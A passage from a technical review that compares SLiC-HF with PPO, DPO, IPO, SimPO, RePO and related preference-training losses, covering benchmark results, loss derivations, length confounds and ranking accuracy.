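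GRPO has no value network, so the count falls to 3p. For mathematics problems, a program can check the answers in place of a reward model, which lowers the count to 2p. The KL penalty is optional, and without it the SFT copy isn't needed either. GRPO still has to generate text during training. In their GRPO and DPO experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs to update the model and another 8 only to generate answers.

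### Results on Reddit summaries

SLiC-HF raised the ranker win rate of the 770-million-parameter T5 from 44.96% to 86.21%. Further fine-tuning on the best of the model's own summaries raised it to only 65.43%, and fine-tuning on the summaries that raters had preferred raised it to 51.65%. Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-1) fell slightly, from 35.10 after supervised fine-tuning to 34.49 after SLiC-HF. Zhao and colleagues had expected this drop, since learning from human preferences gives the model less incentive to match the reference.

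They then asked crowd workers to compare four summaries of each of 100 posts. Three people judged each post, and the majority decided which summary was best:

| | Reference | SFT | Further fine-tuning | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best | 13% | 5% | 5% | 73% |
| Average quality (1–5) | 3.17 | 3.10 | 3.32 | 3.82 |
| Judged factual | 94.16% | 94.85% | 94.85% | 96.56% |

The remaining 4% had no clear preference. The SLiC-HF model was the version that used the best-ranked summaries as cross-entropy targets and had a ranker win rate of 85.51%. The preference for it is much too large to be chance. The difference in factual accuracy is less convincing, since two percentage points are only about six of 300 ratings.

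For the comparison with PPO, Zhao and colleagues did not train a PPO model. They considered it difficult to implement and tune correctly, so they used the summaries that OpenAI had published from its larger model. Raters compared two systems at a time:

| T5 model, 770 million parameters | OpenAI model, 6.7 billion parameters | Raters preferred | Average quality | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
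| SFT | SFT | 56% to 44% | 3.59 and 3.48 | 23.7 and 24.6 |
| SLiC-HF with reward model | PPO | 56% to 44% | 3.78 and 3.70 | 38.4 and 33.0 |
| SLiC-HF with ranking model | PPO | 66% to 34% | 3.85 and 3.61 | 36.9 and 33.0 |

Only the last result is statistically significant. With a reward model, SLiC-HF led PPO by the same margin as the T5 model had led OpenAI's model before preference training. This suggests that the two methods improved their models about equally when SLiC-HF used a reward model, and that SLiC-HF did better only when a ranking model labelled the pairs.

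SLiC-HF also improved a larger model, the 11-billion-parameter T5, whose ranker win rate rose from 62.34% after SFT to 96.10% after SLiC-HF. Zhao and colleagues didn't have people evaluate these summaries, and a score so close to 100% leaves little room to measure further improvement.

### Weaknesses of the comparison with PPO

The two systems differed in much more than the training method. T5 has an encoder that reads the whole post before a decoder writes the summary, while OpenAI's model had only a decoder and almost nine times as many parameters. OpenAI's reward model had 6.7 billion parameters, while the models that judged summaries in SLiC-HF had 11 billion. OpenAI picked the most probable token at each step, whereas Zhao and colleagues used beam search with a width of 4. The smaller model's ability to keep up is impressive, but the larger judging model or the better search may partly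 explain it.

A separate problem with the ranker win rates is that the same model labelled the training pairs and judged the results. The human evaluation shows that the ranker's biases don't explain the whole improvement, but it covered only some of the versions and doesn't confirm the size of the ranker win rates.

Length is probably the most important confound. Average summaries grew from about 24 words after SFT to about 38 after SLiC-HF, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. OpenAI's system also tended toward longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues limited summaries to fewer than 48 tokens, and their models learned to use most of that space. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was also biased toward length. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the new version higher only 63 to 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures), while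 human judges preferred it about 76% of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, the reward model and the judges both favored the new version about 89% of the time.

To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted raters' choices from the identities of the two systems and the log-ratio of their summaries' lengths. Setting the log-ratio to zero gives an estimate for summaries of equal length. With this correction, the preference for their large PPO model over the reference summaries fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length accounted for about a third of that model's lead over SFT.

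As a simpler check, Zhao and colleagues grouped summaries by length relative to the reference and compared average quality ratings within each group. SLiC-HF remained clearly better than SFT and further fine-tuning. They describe its length-controlled win rate against PPO as "similar", so the 66% to 34% result seems to depend partly on SLiC-HF's longer summaries. Length can't be the only reason, because the version with a reward model wrote even longer summaries and won by less.

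According to the paper's list of contributions, SLiC-HF outperforms RLHF on this task. The abstract more cautiously calls it a competitive alternative, and the length-controlled result supports that wording.

### Later comparisons of offline and online training

More recent experiments compare offline methods with reinforcement learning on the same language model, but the offline method is usually DPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs that DPO used. With every dataset, PPO had the higher average score across tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following, but its lead averaged only 0.7 points. It was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse at truthfulness.

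The choice of data mattered far more. DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 with the worst of the five datasets to 61.0 with the best. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's average only from 62.2 to 62.8, although accuracy on school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%.

PPO differs from offline DPO both in its loss and in its use of fresh answers, so a test of the two can't tell which causes the gap. Lanchantin and colleagues separated them by also training Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on fresh answers. The first two columns below show accuracy in percent on mathematics problems, and Arena-Hard scores answers to difficult general requests, with GPT-4o as the judge:

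| Training | NuminaMath | AMC23 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.8 |
| DPO, offline | 36.4 | 28.8 | 38.2 |
| DPO, online | 39.6 | 32.9 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 38.8 | 33.6 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO scores below online DPO and GRPO in every column, and those two are close to each other. The AMC23 figures have standard errors of five to seven points, so they add little. On AlpacaEval, also with GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO scored slightly higher than GRPO, at 62.8% against 59.1%. A preference loss can evidently perform about as well as reinforcement learning if the answers are sampled from the model as it trains. Offline DPO used only answers from the starting model, as SLiC-HF's sample-rank recipe does.

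Online training against a reward model also has drawbacks. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained the model only on general requests, its accuracy on Math500, another set of mathematics problems, dropped from 47.4% to 35.0%. Online DPO was also prone to sudden failures in training, which they reduced by changing an optimizer setting. Adding a cross-entropy term on the preferred answer, like the one in SLiC-HF, didn't improve their online and partly online DPO runs on mathematics. They suggest this is because the preferred answers' likelihoods hadn't fallen much without it.

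*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested a SLiC loss against reinforcement learning, with both methods online. It trained 770-million-parameter T5 models to summarize news articles, using 3-billion-parameter judge models trained on the Reddit comparisons. In comparisons by PaLM 2, the SLiC model's summaries beat those from reinforcement learning 72.8% of the time. SLiC was level with DPO, at 50.7%, and lost to IPO, which won 60.8% of the time.

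This result is less favourable to SLiC-HF than it seems. The loss was a hinge loss measured against a reference model, with fresh pairs at every step. The reinforcement learning method was a simple policy gradient with a KL penalty, not PPO. Calandriello and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint of each method except reinforcement learning by how well it did against a fixed reinforcement learning model, which gave those methods an advantage.

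*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) compared ordinary offline DPO with iterative DPO, which generates and labels new answers in rounds. In controlled experiments, a key reason iterative DPO did better was that it adds an explicit preference model. Zhang then designed an offline method that trains such a model first and transfers its knowledge to the language model. This method performed about as well as iterative DPO with roughly 42% less training time.

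If Zhang is right, a judge is an important part of what makes online methods work, and SLiC-HF's sample-rank recipe already had one, while the direct recipe did not. But a judge isn't always enough. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, the offline version had the same judge as the online ones and still did much worse. How a method uses its judge may also matter. Zhang's method transfers the preference model's probabilities, whereas the hinge loss treats a pair the same whether the ranking model is 51% or 99% sure of its ranking.

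## SLiC-HF compared with DPO and later preference losses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) appeared in May 2023, the same month as SLiC-HF, and became the more widely used method. Both methods train on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Unlike SLiC-HF's loss, DPO's is based on a formula for how often people prefer one answer to another, so its optimum depends on how strong the preference is.

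### How DPO derives its loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the model that would maximize the RLHF objective. Its formula is the one that RSO uses as its target, with a frozen reference model in place of the SFT model:

P*(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

RLHF approaches this model through reinforcement learning. DPO solves the formula for the reward instead:

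r(x, y) = β log [P*(y | x) ÷ P_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), but it isn't needed for comparing two answers to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952, people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues relies on the same assumption. Since β log Z(x) is the same for both answers, it cancels. Putting the model in training in the place of P* and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice gives the DPO loss:

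−log σ(β log [P(y⁺ | x) ÷ P_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [P(y⁻ | x) ÷ P_ref(y⁻ | x)])

Let d be the log-likelihood of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer under the model being trained, and let d_ref be the same difference under the reference model. With h = d − d_ref, the DPO loss can be written as log(1 + e^(−βh)).

In the earlier example, the pair's log-likelihoods went from −42 and −40 to −40.5 and −41.8. The lead rose from −2 to 1.3, so h is 3.3. The SLiC-HF hinge loss with a margin of 1 falls from 3 to 0, and the pair stops contributing to it. The DPO loss with β = 0.1 falls only from 0.69 to 0.54. The pair's weight in DPO's gradient, βσ(−βh), falls from 0.050 to 0.042, so DPO still pushes the answers apart almost as hard as at the start. The weight halves only when h reaches 11.

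Rafailov and colleagues consider this gradual weighting important because a version of DPO without it could make the model degenerate. SLiC-HF also gives every pair below the margin the same weight, but its ranking loss stops updating the model on a pair once the margin is reached, and it adds a cross-entropy term. The unweighted version of DPO has neither feature, so their result doesn't show that SLiC-HF would degenerate too.

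### Logistic, hinge and squared losses

Replacing DPO's logistic function with a hinge gives max(0, 1 − βh), the hinge loss with a reference model used in several experiments above. Liu and colleagues explain that DPO corresponds to logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each of two classes, and the hinge loss to a support vector machine, which only finds a boundary between the classes with a margin on each side.

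The original SLiC-HF loss uses d instead of h, without this normalization by the reference model, so a pair with zero hinge loss always has the preferred answer ahead by at least δ. With the normalized hinge and β = 0.1, the loss reaches zero when the preferred answer's lead has grown by 10 relative to the reference model. If the reference model had the preferred answer behind by 20, it is still behind by 10 at that point. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves a similar result for the squared loss of identity preference optimization (IPO).

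Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, put these losses into a common form, f(βh), where f is a convex function that slopes downward at zero:

| Method | f(z), with z = βh | Effect on a pair with a large z |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−z)) | pushes the answers further apart, ever more weakly |
| SLiC, normalized | max(0, 1 − z) | none |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | pulls the lead back toward z = 1 |

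The table leaves out SLiC-HF's cross-entropy term, so it covers only part of the original method. Other convex functions from the classification literature also fit the form. For example, AdaBoost's exponential loss gives a preference loss that nobody had proposed before.

Near the start of training, when h is small, any smooth f behaves approximately like the squared loss. One term increases the preferred answer's lead, and a second, proportional to h², keeps the model close to the reference. The hinge loss is linear near h = 0, so it lacks the second term and limits how far the model moves from the reference only by becoming flat once the loss reaches zero.

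Tang and colleagues illustrate the difference with three possible answers. The first always beats the other two, the second always beats the third, and the reference model gives all three the same probability. With β = 1, the logistic loss still drives the probability of the first answer toward 1, whereas the hinge and squared losses keep the model closer to the reference. Tang and colleagues add that real preferences are rarely so consistent, and that the logistic loss behaves reasonably well in practice.

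None of these losses controls the KL divergence the way the RLHF objective does. The term in h² restrains the model only on the answers in the training pairs. Tang and colleagues show that this term has the same gradient as the KL penalty if the answers come from the current model, but in offline training they don't. The model can therefore drift on text outside the training pairs.

### When raters disagree

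Suppose that many raters compare the same two answers, and 60% prefer A while 40% prefer B. The training data then contain the pair in both orders. With d as the lead of A over B, the average hinge loss for leads between 0 and δ is

0.6(δ − d) + 0.4(δ + d) = δ − 0.2d

which falls as the lead grows. Beyond δ, the majority's pairs have zero loss and only 0.4(δ + d) remains, which rises. The minimum is at a lead of exactly δ. The same holds for any majority short of unanimity, because the loss always falls up to δ and rises after it. With δ = 1, A ends up 2.7 times as probable as B whether the split is 51/49 or 90/10.

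The logistic loss instead has its minimum at the log-odds of the preference, a standard result that Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) restate in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. For DPO with a preference probability of 0.6, the minimum is at βh = log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), so training multiplies the reference model's odds by (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

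IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the loss (h − 1/(2τ))², where τ sets the strength of the regularization. Over a 60/40 split, the average loss is smallest at h = 0.2 × 1/(2τ), where 0.2 is the difference between the two shares. The table gives the odds of A against B for SLiC-HF. For DPO and IPO, it gives the factor by which training multiplies the reference model's odds.

| Split | SLiC-HF hinge, δ = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
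|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 60/40 | 2.7 | 58 | 2.7 |
| 90/10 | 2.7 | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 100/0 | 2.7 or more | no limit | 148 |

DPO's large factors come from the small β, and RLHF with the same β and a Bradley–Terry reward would have the same optimum. With β = 1, DPO would multiply the odds by 1.5, which matches the raters' split. The factors apply to whole answers, so for an answer of 300 tokens, a factor of 3.5 billion amounts to about 0.07 in log-likelihood per token.

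The strength of a preference still affects how steeply the hinge loss falls on the way to δ, with a slope of 0.02 for a 51/49 split and 0.8 for a 90/10 split. A weak preference may therefore never reach the margin if training is short or another term, such as the cross-entropy term, opposes it. Suppose the cross-entropy target is the preferred answer, δ and λ are both 1, and A and B are the only possible answers. The sum of the two terms is then smallest at odds of 1.1 to 1 for a 51/49 split, 2.7 to 1 for 60/40 and 4 to 1 for 90/10. If the target is instead a reference summary, as in one version of the original method, the cross-entropy term carries no information about how the raters split.

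These calculations assume that training reaches the minimum and can set each pair's lead separately, but the leads constrain one another. Suppose that raters split 60/40 for A over B, for B over C and for A over C. The lead of A over C is the sum of the other two, so they can't all equal δ. The total hinge loss is smallest when A leads C by δ and B is anywhere from level with C to level with A.

DPO can't fit these preferences either. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A is preferred to B 60/40 and B to C 60/40, then A must be preferred to C 69/31. Minimizing the logistic loss gives about 57/43 for the neighbouring pairs and 63/37 for A over C. Wills and colleagues measure this kind of mismatch by adding the log-odds around a triangle of answers, A over B, B over C and C over A. The sum is zero for every triangle only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. They prove, under some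 assumptions about how extreme the preferences can be, that the mismatch sets a lower limit on DPO's excess loss, and that a larger model cannot remove this limit.

*Cal-DPO* (2024) describes not requiring Bradley–Terry preferences as a potential advantage of SLiC and IPO. The justifications for their losses don't assume such preferences, but both methods still give every answer a single score and compare the scores. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no such scores can reproduce their choices.

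In practice, a pair often has only one label, which has the same effect on the loss as a unanimous vote. The sample-rank recipe also gives each pair a single label, however unsure the ranking model is. With such labels, the hinge loss is zero once the lead reaches δ, but DPO's loss keeps falling as the lead grows, and the lead stays finite only if pairs are similar to one another or training stops early. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that the argument for IPO was that DPO overfits and effectively ignores the KL term when preferences are nearly deterministic.

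IPO avoids the problem by replacing the reward in the RLHF objective with the probability that an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the optimum of this objective, in which the exponent contains that probability divided by the regularization strength. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the odds between two answers can change only by a limited factor. Winata and colleagues mention a synthetic experiment in which DPO tended to overfit and IPO did not.

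### Length normalization and the return of the hinge

Most later losses recombine a few components: the shape of the loss curve, the reference model, division by length and the cross-entropy term. The table follows the formulas in the comparisons by Meng and colleagues and by Wu, Huang and colleagues (*RePO*, 2025).

| Loss | Curve | Reference model | Divides by length | Cross-entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
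| SLiC-HF (2023) | hinge with margin | no | no | yes |
| RRHF (2023) | hinge without margin | no | yes | yes |
| DPO (2023) | logistic | yes | no | no |
| IPO (2023) | squared | yes | no | no |
| CPO (2024) | logistic | no | no | yes |
| SimPO (2024) | logistic with margin | no | yes | no |
| RePO (2025) | hinge with margin | no | yes | no |

RRHF is the closest to SLiC-HF in time and form. It scores several answers to each prompt with a reward model or human raters, and penalizes every pair whose average log-likelihoods are in the wrong order. Its ranking loss has no margin, so it is zero when two answers have equal average log-likelihoods. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which was first successful in machine translation, is essentially SLiC-HF with a logistic loss instead of the hinge loss.

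SimPO, or simple preference optimization, drops both the reference model and the cross-entropy term. Its loss is

−log σ(β × [average log-likelihood of y⁺ − average log-likelihood of y⁻] − γ)

where the averages are per token and γ is a margin. Meng and colleagues argue that training should use roughly the quantity that guides decoding, whereas DPO optimizes a ratio to a reference model that plays no part once training is over.

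Length normalization mattered more than the margin, SimPO's other addition. In tests with a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, SimPO had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 21.5%. This fell to 16.8% without the margin and 11.9% without length normalization, and the model without normalization wrote long, repetitive text. The correlation between an answer's length and its average log-likelihood was 0.82 without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO falls in between because it divides an answer's likelihood by its likelihood under the reference model, which is also low for long answers, so part of the length effect cancels. SLiC-HF doesn't use this ratio or normalize by length.

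Leaving out the reference model saves less memory than the size of that model suggests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is the size of the second copy. But on Llama 3 8B, Meng and colleagues measured only about 10% less memory per GPU and 20% less running time for SimPO than for a standard implementation of DPO. They also note that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if the software ran the reference model separately from the training steps. This is possible because the pairs are fixed, so their reference likelihoods never change. Offline DPO could match SLiC-HF's memory use in the same way.

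Without a reference model, the policy is less constrained to stay close to its starting point. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, SimPO can be less stable than DPO in aggressive training. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with proper tuning, but concede that reward hacking is possible in principle.

RePO (ReLU-based preference optimization) returns to a hinge loss like SLiC-HF's. Its loss is ReLU(γ − M) = max(0, γ − M), where M is the preferred answer's lead in average log-likelihood per token and γ is the margin. Wu and colleagues arrived at it by studying SimPO's gradient, in which each pair has the weight σ(β(γ − M)). As β grows, this weight approaches 1 when M is below γ and 0 when M is above it, which matches the weighting in a hinge loss's gradient. In their tests, SimPO improved as they raised β from 1 to 10, and RePO performed about as well as SimPO with a large β.

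Wu and colleagues describe RePO's cutoff as a way of filtering data. In one run, the share of pairs past the margin rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400, so about half the pairs no longer affected training. The margin γ still needed tuning, since very small and very large values both gave worse answers. They also prove that the hinge is the closest convex approximation from below to a loss that counts misranked pairs, and credit this for RePO's robustness to poor local minima. But the proof is about the loss as a function of the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, and that lead is a complicated function of the model's weights, so the argument doesn't carry over to training a neural network.

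### Benchmarks that include SLiC-HF

The broadest comparison comes from Meng and colleagues in 2024. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with each loss on the same pairs. In the "base" settings, they fine-tuned the models themselves and used stored pairs from UltraFeedback. In the "instruct" settings, they started from the released chat models and created new pairs by sampling five answers to each prompt and keeping the best and the worst according to a ranking model. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates in percent against GPT-4 Turbo:

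| Loss | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SLiC-HF improved every model but trailed DPO by 3 to 13 points and SimPO by 8 to 18. Sampling error on the raw win rate is about one point, so chance doesn't explain these gaps. On Arena-Hard, however, SLiC-HF beat DPO for Mistral instruct, 18.9% to 16.3%.

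The same models did quite differently on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These figures are accuracies in percent:

| Loss | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 33.7 | 39.7 | 48.8 | 66.6 |
| RRHF | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
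| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |

SLiC-HF kept nearly all of the starting model's accuracy on mathematics or improved on it, whereas DPO and SimPO each lost at least 18 points on Llama 3 instruct. The cross-entropy term in SLiC-HF is a plausible reason, since CPO also has one and shows the same pattern. Meng and colleagues give this explanation for ORPO, another loss with such a term. But RRHF has one too, and its accuracy dropped to 4.8% on Mistral base, so the term alone does not guarantee that a model stays accurate. SLiC-HF may also have preserved accuracy because it changed the models less, which would fit its small gains on AlpacaEval.

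Another reason for caution is that the margins tested for SLiC-HF were small for long answers. Meng and colleagues searched learning rates separately for every method, and for SLiC-HF they tried margins from 0.1 to 2 and four values of λ. SLiC-HF therefore stopped pushing a pair apart at a total lead of 2 or less. SimPO's settings for Llama 3 instruct correspond to a margin of 0.56 per token, or 168 for two answers of 300 tokens each. The 2022 method used a margin of 10, and Liu and colleagues found that 20 worked better than 2 even for short summaries. A larger margin might have raised SLiC-HF's win rates or worsened the length bias.

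Wu and colleagues repeated much of the comparison in 2025 and added Gemma 2 9B. They also trained with a hinge on DPO's own ratio, which is the normalized SLiC loss. Their results make it possible to separate the shape of the curve from the quantity that it acts on. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates in percent, for Llama 3 8B with pairs labelled by a stronger reward model and for Gemma 2:

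| Quantity in the loss | Llama 3, logistic | Llama 3, hinge | Gemma 2, logistic | Gemma 2, hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood relative to a reference model | 48.2 (DPO) | 50.3 | 70.4 (DPO) | 73.8 |
| Average log-likelihood per token | 55.6 (SimPO) | 57.7 (RePO) | 72.4 (SimPO) | 73.6 (RePO) |
| Total log-likelihood, plus cross-entropy | 36.5 (CPO) | 33.9 (SLiC-HF) | 56.4 (CPO) | 65.1 (SLiC-HF) |

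The hinge does slightly better than the logistic curve in the first two rows, and the bottom row has the worst results with either curve. SLiC-HF's weak results on these benchmarks therefore seem to come from using total log-likelihoods without a reference model, the cross-entropy term or its small margins, rather than the hinge itself. The experiments of Liu and colleagues on Reddit summaries also suggest this, since the normalized hinge performed nearly as well as DPO there.

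Wu and colleagues were promoting a hinge loss, and some of their baselines appear not to be new runs. Their SLiC-HF scores for Mistral instruct and for Llama 3 with the original pairs are identical to those of Meng and colleagues. But DPO's score for Mistral instruct drops from 26.8% in the earlier table to 20.3% in theirs, which moves DPO from above SLiC-HF to below it. A difference of a few points between two losses in a single paper is weak evidence that one is better.

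### How much the choice of loss matters

Tang and colleagues made the fairest comparison of the losses themselves, because they varied β widely for each one. They had an 11-billion-parameter model relabel pairs of Reddit summaries and then judge the results. All six losses, including the normalized hinge, reached similar peak performance at a similar KL divergence from the starting model, but the β required was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for the logistic and hinge losses. With human labels and PaLM 2 as the judge, the losses again performed about equally, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. Comparing losses at a single shared β can therefore favor one loss only because that β suits it.

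The training data can matter as much as the loss. When Wu and colleagues switched to pairs labelled by the stronger reward model, the win rate of Llama 3 8B rose from 26.9% to 33.9% with SLiC-HF, from 40.2% to 48.2% with DPO and from 43.8% to 55.6% with SimPO, leaving the order of the three unchanged. With the data fixed, replacing a logistic curve with a hinge usually makes little difference, but changing the quantity inside the curve, especially how it handles length, can make a large one, at least on open-ended requests with long answers. All of these tests used models of at most 9 billion parameters from 2024 or earlier, and the results may differ for larger models.

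In research from 2025 and 2026, SLiC-HF appears mainly as a baseline or a predecessor of newer losses. Wu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues included it in experiments in 2025, and the SLIME loss of 2026 has a similar form. Wills and colleagues cite it among the alternatives to DPO. The TRL library also offers a hinge loss, but the version described earlier uses a reference model, which makes it closer to DPO than to SLiC-HF.

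New work more often starts from DPO than from SLiC-HF. For example, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) modifies DPO to limit how far training suppresses rejected answers, and compares the result with four earlier remedies, including IPO and Cal-DPO but not SLiC-HF.

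## Do the trained probabilities rank answers correctly?

SLiC-HF acts on the order of the likelihoods a model assigns to answers, while win rates measure the text the model writes. That text may improve without the model ordering a given pair of answers any better. The closest direct test of the order comes from a closely related method that took its rankings from an automatic judge. Most of the other evidence comes from DPO.

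### Ranking summaries by consistency

*Calibrating Likelihoods towards Consistency in Summarization Models* (Zablotskaia, Khalman et al., 2023) kept the SLiC loss but changed what the ranking is based on. SLiC and BRIO both reward similarity to a reference summary, and references are often unfaithful to their source. In XSUM, raters found that the article fully supported only 60% of the reference summaries. Models trained on such references learn to write unfaithful summaries too. For example, one news report described a woman who survived a cheetah attack by playing dead, but before calibration, the model's summary said she was mauled to death and awarded a six-figure sum.

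The new method, SLiC-NLI, is named after natural language inference, the task of determining whether one text implies another. A fine-tuned T5 model with 770 million parameters generates several summaries of each training document. A second T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, estimates the probability that the document implies each summary. Training then applies the hinge loss to random pairs of summaries, treating the higher-scoring one as preferred, with a KL term as the regularizer. Because the scores estimate consistency with the document rather than human preference, a dull summary that leaves out the main point can still get a perfect score.

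*Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (2022) notes that entailment models are generally poorly calibrated. A score of 0.8 may therefore not mean an 80% chance that the text is consistent. This matters less because the hinge loss uses only the order of the scores.

Length caused more trouble. Entailment scores rose slightly with length, and strongly calibrated models exploited this, often by repeating the same sentence. Zablotskaia and colleagues therefore tested a correction that compares a summary's length with that of the reference:

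f(y) = 1 − |1 − length of y ÷ length of reference|

max(0, β − αf(y⁺) log P(y⁺ | x) + αf(y⁻) log P(y⁻ | x))

With a reference of 20 tokens, f is 1 for a summary of 20 tokens, 0.5 for one of 30 and −0.25 for one of 45. This factor scales how much the loss raises or lowers each summary's probability, so a consistent summary of the wrong length gains less. When a summary is more than twice as long as the reference, f is negative, so the loss lowers the probability of a preferred summary and, oddly, raises that of a rejected one.

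The table shows average entailment scores on the test sets and the share of summaries that raters judged fully supported, all in percent. ForumSum consists of conversations from internet forums.

| Dataset | Entailment, fine-tuned | Entailment, SLiC-NLI | Entailment, with length correction | Raters, fine-tuned | Raters, SLiC-NLI | Raters, with length correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | 48.5 | 80.0 | 74.2 | 67 | 85 | 82 |
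| SAMSum | 73.0 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 88 | 93 | 91 |
| RedditTIFU-long | 69.1 | 85.8 | 80.9 | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| ForumSum | 73.0 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 92 | 89 | 94 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 92.6 | 94.6 | 94.2 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

The entailment scores rose on all five datasets, but the same entailment model had ranked the training pairs. The human ratings show a clear gain only on XSUM, where the fine-tuned model was most often wrong. Raters saw 100 documents per dataset, so the differences on the other datasets amount to a handful of summaries. Zablotskaia and colleagues write that calibration consistently improved quality and factuality. That is too strong, because on ForumSum the uncorrected version was rated slightly less factual than the fine-tuned model, and on Reddit posts neither version improved average quality. Still, the source of the ranking evidently matters a great deal, since their own run of ordinary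 SLiC, which ranks by similarity to the reference, raised the XSUM entailment score only to 51.9%.

The gains came with drawbacks. ROUGE-1 on XSUM fell from 44.0 to 38.2, though some of this drop would be expected from a model that stops imitating unsupported references. On SAMSum, average length grew from 18.6 to 30.0, and the correction brought it back to 20.6. On CNN/DailyMail, the share of repeated tokens rose from 2.7% to 15.7%, or to 6.1% with the correction.

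Zablotskaia and colleagues also checked whether the likelihoods themselves had come to match the entailment scores. They used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated:

| Strength of calibration | All candidates from beam search | Most likely candidate only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 0.0001 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
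| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The match improved steadily with stronger calibration and roughly doubled, but it remained weak. The correlations also pool summaries of different documents, so they don't quite measure rank calibration. The last column has one summary per document, so it reflects only comparisons between documents, which the loss never makes. The correlation in that column also roughly doubled, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use likelihood as a warning sign. The paper doesn't test the ranking directly, which would mean calculating the correlation separately for each document.

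### Ranking accuracy after preference training

The results for human preferences are less encouraging. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on AlpacaFarm, a set of requests for which several people had compared two answers. They tested four chat models with about seven billion parameters that had been tuned with DPO or RLHF. The models ranked 53–54% of the pairs correctly by average log-likelihood per token, but only 40–42% by total log-likelihood, which SLiC-HF trains. The second result is worse than guessing. Preferred answers are usually longer, and longer answers have lower totals.

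Preference training seems to have changed these figures very little. After DPO, Zephyr 7B went from 54.5% to 54.3% per token and from 41.5% to 42.1% in total. Tulu 2 7B went from 53.2% to 53.4% per token and from 41.9% to 42.1% in total.

Chen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy these models would have if training had reached the exact optimum of its objective for the AlpacaFarm pairs. For three of the four models, the median accuracy over a range of β values was 97–99%. This standard is demanding because a model can hardly reach the optimum for pairs outside its training data.

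They avoided that problem in their own training runs by tracking pairs that the model was training on. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues. In a run with Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. The training loss had still fallen, mostly because DPO had widened the gap between the two answers in pairs that were already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

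A short theorem explains how the loss can fall without correcting the order. Let c be the lead of the rejected answer under the reference model:

c = log P_ref(y⁻ | x) − log P_ref(y⁺ | x)

The trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss on the pair is at most

−log σ(βc) = log(1 + e^(−βc))

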